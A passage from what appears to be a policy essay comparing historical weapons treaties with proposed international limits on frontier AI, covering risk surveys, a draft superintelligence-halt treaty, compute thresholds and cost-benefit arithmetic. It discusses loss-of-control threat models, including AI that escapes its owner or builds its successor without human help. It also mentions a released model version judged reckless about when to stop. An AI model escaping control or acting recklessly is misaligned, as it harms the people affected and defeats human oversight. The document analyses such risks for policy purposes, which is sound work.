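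Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument against treating a median estimate as a measurement. But they do not show that the risk is negligible, and they recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would be useful even if the risk turned out to be tiny. This is close to the reasoning behind the weapons bans that required states to give up little. The surveys can still support the limited claim that a substantial share of AI researchers do not regard catastrophe as a remote possibility. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

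Bengio and colleagues describe in words how expert opinion on loss of control varies. They write that some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be. Kapoor contributed to their report, and Narayanan was an adviser.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect. Governments may entrench ineffective or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. David Collingridge described much the same dilemma for technology in general in 1980. Bengio and colleagues add that it is worse for AI because the companies hold much of the relevant information and have commercial reasons not to share it. They do not recommend which mistake governments should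 prefer to risk.

One way to postpone the choice is an "if-then" commitment, in which a company promises to add specified protections if a model reaches a specified level of ability. This doesn't require people to agree on the probability of catastrophe, but they must agree on whether a model has reached the threshold, and that is already in doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

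Evidence about what companies give up by holding back is scarcer still, although they have begun to supply some. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety after the incidents. Anthropic has also described an earlier choice, made while training Mythos 5, between two versions of the model, one of which had extra training on when to stop and accept failure. Its employees found the version without this training much more usable, and safety tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two, so Anthropic released that version. It is now reasonably confident that leaving out the extra training was a mistake.

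## Do the arguments that worked for weapons work for AI?

Governments restricted weapons without knowing how likely the feared harm was, because their reasons didn't depend on that probability. Nobody could control germs after releasing them, armies had little use for blinding lasers, and a defence of American cities might have led Moscow to build more missiles. People who want limits on AI now use versions of these arguments.

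The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the halt. The treaty would ban large training runs, put most AI chips under inspection and restrict research on better training methods, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI systems.

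### Would anyone want AI they could not control?

In 1969 the unpredictability of germs made them more dangerous to bystanders and less useful to generals. Loss of control over AI would in theory have the same two effects, because a system that escapes its owner is no use to the owner and may harm the owner too. Scher and colleagues rely on this argument. They point out that a model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights set by automated training, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can adjust these weights by hand to give the model a chosen goal, or predict with certainty how it will act in unfamiliar situations. They conclude that a superintelligence built this way would threaten every country, including the one that built it.

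The comparison between weapons and AI holds better for harm than for usefulness. Armies could not control the wind, but AI companies keep making their models more reliable, and imperfect models still sell. A model can even be both useful and reckless, as Anthropic found with the two versions of Mythos 5.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that AI is dangerous but rejects a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies train models, test them and hold them back when something looks wrong, so it is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. In terms of the break-even rule, he believes this care can lower the probability of catastrophe enough without a halt. Scher and colleagues believe nobody yet knows how to do that for superintelligence.

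The best argument for treating AI more cautiously than most weapons is that the harm might be permanent. A government that wrongly refused the laser protocol in 1995 could have joined later, while one that wrongly allowed a dangerous AI system might be unable to correct the mistake. A government could therefore reasonably give up some benefits to wait and learn more. But a pause may also be hard to reverse if a rival uses it to take the lead.

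### Useful to armies and everyone else

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), by two researchers at an American think tank, compares past attempts to restrict weapons. They conclude that states weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", and that military value matters most. Restrictions are also more likely to succeed when the rules are clear, states can comply and check that others do, and few countries have to agree.

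The most important of these arguments, that armed forces don't need the weapon, works badly for AI. In 1995 a Pentagon official could say that there were no ascertainable military requirements for blinding people, but no official could say that about AI. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, partly because AI has many civilian uses, although states might still restrict particular applications.

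Scher and colleagues try to avoid this problem by limiting future systems. Since nobody has built a superintelligence, no army would have to give up one it relied on. The environmental warfare treaty was easier to accept for a similar reason. But American officials in 1974 mostly doubted that they would ever want to steer a typhoon, whereas governments may expect superintelligence to be decisive and so be reluctant to renounce it even before it exists.

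The draft's limit also comes too late to apply to every model. Scher and colleagues estimate that companies had already trained 50 to 100 models above it by mid-2025. Many of these are available to download, so nobody can recall them, and the draft would only prevent people from modifying them heavily.

The small number of countries involved is more encouraging. A few companies in the United States and China do most of the leading AI work, so a deal between the two governments would cover much of it, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did for missile defences. The draft treaty gives each government a veto over the coalition's decisions.

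### Would restraint stop a race?

Advocates of AI limits argue, much as Robert McNamara did about missile defences, that each side speeds up because it fears the other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and finds that scholars tend not to call competition over AI as a whole an arms race, because the technology has so many uses. A Chinese company would still have customers to serve if American companies stopped, so American restraint would remove only one of its reasons to build better models.

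A country that paused AI development alone would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Nixon could give up germ weapons unilaterally because he had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack, but the United States has no comparable substitute for leading AI systems.

Whether the two countries would both accept a halt depends on how dangerous each thinks its own AI would be. Suppose a government expects to gain 10 from building superintelligence first, but to lose 90 if it loses control. If p is the probability of losing control, the expected value of building it is

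10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p

The expected gain is positive when p is below 10 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 20 per cent should not build the system even if it could get away with cheating. A rival that puts the risk at 5 per cent would still expect to gain 5 from building it, so the first government would still be in danger. In this example, an agreement is much easier if both governments believe that building the system would endanger them.

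Hatz draws a related lesson from nuclear history. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as an attempt to keep the American lead. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

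Both the United States and China could object to the draft AI treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that it would give up the American lead in AI, since American companies could no longer use their larger supply of chips to train bigger models. But Chinese officials might object that American companies would keep the better models they already had.

Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even though AI is digital, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Even learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative. The Baruch Plan also shows that governments will briefly consider radical proposals after a technological shock, though it doesn't show that such proposals work.

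### Horror without a wound

Campaigners against blinding lasers did not need a forecast, because they could describe what the weapon did to one soldier and the law of war already prohibited unnecessary suffering. Loss of control over AI has no characteristic injury. People campaigning to prevent it have to appeal to extinction or permanent loss of freedom, and how seriously others take those outcomes depends on how likely they seem.

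But Scharre and Lamberth count threats to the political and social order as part of a weapon's perceived horribleness, and fear of AI fits that description better. People also object on grounds of consent. Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it would be safe. Someone can object to a company risking other people's lives without claiming that disaster is likely. This resembles the objection to letting machines decide to kill.

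The objection to AI based on consent is weaker than the case against blinding weapons in one respect, because a treaty would also impose something on people without their individual consent, by denying them AI systems they might want. Anyone who makes this objection therefore needs to explain who should decide.

### Too early and too late

Senator Pell wanted to ban environmental warfare before anyone had developed a technique worth keeping. Advocates of AI limits also wanted to act early, but governments were hard to persuade while the systems looked harmless. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) recalls that AI once seemed no more important than a consumer app, and that nobody knew exactly what form its radical effects would take. He writes that safety advocates therefore asked mostly for transparency and other measures that kept options open.

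By the time the dangers were easier to demonstrate, companies had invested heavily in AI. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. Superintelligence itself may still be in the early stage of the dilemma, because nobody sells it, but the companies trying to build it already have investors and employees who expect to profit.

The campaign against blinding lasers benefited when Norinco put the ZM-87 laser weapon on sale in 1995. AI companies now warn about what their own work may soon produce. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, and said the trend pointed towards AI that designs its own successor without human help. Anthropic did not consider this inevitable but thought it could happen before most institutions were ready.

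The laser was also easier to judge because Norinco advertised its ability to injure eyes, the harm campaigners wanted to ban. AI companies advertise help with coding and office work, so governments have to infer the danger of losing control from the same abilities that make the product valuable. A warning that powerful AI is imminent may therefore frighten one official and persuade another to invest more.

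### What would a halt have to prevent to be worthwhile?

The American biological weapons programme cost $36.4 million in a year. According to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending totalling about $740 billion in 2026, much of it for data centres. Even after allowing for inflation, that is thousands of times more.

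The spending figure is useful for a rough calculation, but it is not the same as the cost of restraint. A company that cannot build a data centre keeps its money but loses the profit it expected, and its customers lose a product they might have valued. However, not all data centres train new models, and the draft treaty would allow many to keep running.

Suppose a halt costs $740 billion a year for ten years, or $7.4 trillion. Suppose also that losing control of AI would kill all 8 billion people, and that we count each life as worth $1 million, which gives a loss of $8,000 trillion. If the halt removed the danger completely, the break-even probability would be

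7.4 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 0.09 per cent

If the halt removed only a quarter of the danger, the probability would have to be above 0.37 per cent. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was almost the same, at 0.38 per cent. Their estimate covers the rest of the century, however, so a ten-year halt would remove a quarter of the danger only if people used the time to make later systems safer.

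The break-even probability is higher if a government considers only its own citizens. The United States has about 340 million people, so on the same assumptions its loss would be $340 trillion. If it paid the whole cost of the halt, the break-even probability would be about 2.2 per cent, even if the halt succeeded completely. A treaty can therefore be worthwhile for the world without appearing so to the government that would give up the most.

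Restraint might also lead to deaths. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo beneficial uses of AI. Nobody knows how many people would die if the halt delayed medical advances, but if the number were 50 million, those deaths would add $50 trillion to the treaty's cost and raise the worldwide break-even probability from 0.09 to about 0.7 per cent.

These calculations make a halt look more worthwhile than the spending figure alone suggests, because the possible loss is so large. People who agree about the spending can still disagree about a treaty, because the result depends on how much a halt would reduce the danger if rivals cheated.

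### Measuring what a treaty would ban

The 1975 Soviet proposal to ban undiscovered weapons of mass destruction failed partly because nobody could say what it covered. Superintelligence has a similar problem. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test a model for that ability until it exists, and by then it might be too late.

Those who propose AI agreements would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore propose limits on the computing power used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals whose limits differ by a factor of up to 10,000. The table compares some of these with limits from laws and company proposals.

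| Operations | Proposal or rule |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | The researchers Miotti and Wasil's limit for a global cap |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues' level for inspection and approval |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues' ban |
| 10²⁵ | The European Union's level for models with "systemic risk"; Anthropic's recommendation since June 2026 |
| 10²⁶ | The reporting level in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked |

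Inspectors can look for computing power because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The draft treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they could perform 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ and 200 years to reach 10²⁶.

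The limits in the environmental and laser treaties, such as an affected area of several hundred square kilometres or vision reduced to 20/200, describe harm after it has happened. Inspectors can measure computing power beforehand, so a limit on it is closer to the limit of 100 interceptors at each missile defence site. That is an advantage when the harm might be irreversible. But unlike a limit based on harm, a limit on computing power can become outdated, because the amount needed to make a dangerous system keeps falling.

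In their draft, Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap dozens of large warships. These treaties show that states can accept numerical limits, including limits below what they already have. Scher and colleagues caution that the precedents show such rules are feasible but don't show that they will work for AI.

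### Anthropic's 2026 models

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records. Kaplan attributed this to better algorithms. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that his colleague Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models and had left the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation. McCandlish also thought the lower limit Anthropic recommends might affect his own company more than most others.

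The disclosure is a serious problem for rules that begin at 10²⁶ operations, though it does not show that leading models would escape the draft treaty, whose ban begins at 10²⁴. It does support the concern behind the draft's low limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years and 1.5 × 10²² in eight. Sixteen unmonitored chips could perform 1.5 × 10²² operations in about eleven days.

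backslashN, an anonymous poster on the LessWrong forum, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking computing power (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the most dangerous abilities need. He noted that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest might have used more computing power. On Nesov's view, a treaty might still work for a while, but each improvement in training methods would shorten that period.

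Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too. Medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list. This resembles Agreed Statement D of the missile defence treaty, under which a new kind of defence stayed illegal until both governments agreed to allow it. Under the draft, anyone who exceeded its limits without permission would also be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and the developer would have to prove otherwise.

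The research restrictions would be a much greater concession than the earlier weapons treaties required, since neither the biological nor the environmental warfare treaty bans research. Scher and colleagues call their restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the computing limit effective. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so governments could monitor them partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

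Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that AI companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback on their answers or actions. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Limiting loss alone might encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which can create other safety problems.

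Another option is to limit the computing power that companies use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI caused less than half of the recent acceleration in the company's research, compared with METR's estimate of 80 per cent. The reason given is that Anthropic had probably also increased its computing power for experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies divide their computing power, how much AI research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents. Outsiders would find these harder to check than the number of chips in a building, but they are closer to what governments fear.

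AI is therefore easier to define for a treaty than the unknown weapons of 1975, but a computing limit would need frequent revision. Miotti and Wasil suggest a yearly meeting in Geneva, while other researchers suggest reviewing thresholds every couple of months. By contrast, fewer than ten governments wanted a review conference for the environmental warfare treaty in 2013.

### How would a halt end?

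The five-year ban on bombing from balloons expired in 1904 before governments met to reconsider it. Writers of AI treaties must also decide what should happen when a restriction has served its purpose, or when one side thinks it has. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined existing treaties, including those on missile defences and biological weapons. None sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty, and most explain only how an individual state can leave.

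Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a consensus that safety methods for superintelligence work, backed by years of success. Finke doubts governments would accept such a decision from a panel of experts. A government that worries more about unemployment than extinction, or is less cautious than the panel, might see the panel as a threat to its sovereignty.

A fixed time limit is easier to check but gives companies a date to prepare for. They could collect data and plan new models during the halt, then start training them the day it ended, and they would know when to lobby against renewal. As a compromise, Finke recommends a first period of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for allowing more development. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with about four months' notice. The missile defence treaty required six, but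 Finke points out that a company has built a large data centre in about four months, so a country might need to respond quickly to a newcomer.

An agreement to keep the halt in place until researchers prove that AI is safe might never end. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over this burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil think developers should provide positive evidence of safety. Righetti assumes that governments will first need convincing evidence of danger, and proposes designing tests to supply it, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices make biological weapons. The 2026 trial with novices was similar, but its result was too uncertain to settle the question.

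### What governments and companies have accepted

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. This is better evidence of concern than a statement by outsiders, because the signatories know the work and their employers might lose money from a slowdown. But they asked only for the tools, and did not have to agree on when to use them.

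In September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the administration calls AI in general "Super Intelligence", so the title does not mean the companies agreed to stop building the systems the draft treaty covers. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

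In November, Amodei asked for more, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. It would also set "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and let the government block risky training. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His company voluntarily delayed the start of pretraining for its next model to January 2027.

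David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can afford auditors more easily than a small competitor can. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside the company.

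A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Russia may have had selfish reasons for proposing the 1868 ban on explosive bullets, but the ban spared soldiers needless suffering. A better test of Amodei's proposals is whether they would limit Anthropic as much as its competitors. The lower computing threshold might do so, if McCandlish is right, but outsiders can't check this because they have no training figures from other companies.

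Britain has started with principles. In a speech on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Few governments would object to keeping humans in control, which makes agreement easier. But a compact without measurable limits might not require anyone to change a training run.

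Auditors, evaluators and safety teams cost far less than a ban on large training runs, so a small reduction in risk is enough to justify them. Governments and companies can accept such measures while disagreeing widely about the probability of catastrophe, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they would accept a ban.

A company can abandon a voluntary pledge when it becomes expensive, and it cannot make a competitor keep the same promise. A treaty binds governments, which can then pass laws that bind companies. The Council of Europe's AI treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not cap training. The European Union's rules bind companies in its market and add duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but do not ban those models.

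A pledge can still make a later treaty easier to accept. Because Nixon had already renounced biological weapons, the United States had to give up almost nothing more under the later treaty. The companies' current pledges would make a treaty on auditing easier to accept in the same way, but not a treaty on computing power, because no company has agreed to a permanent limit. The United States and China have gone no further than an incident hotline, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote. The hotline does not require either country to train fewer or smaller models.
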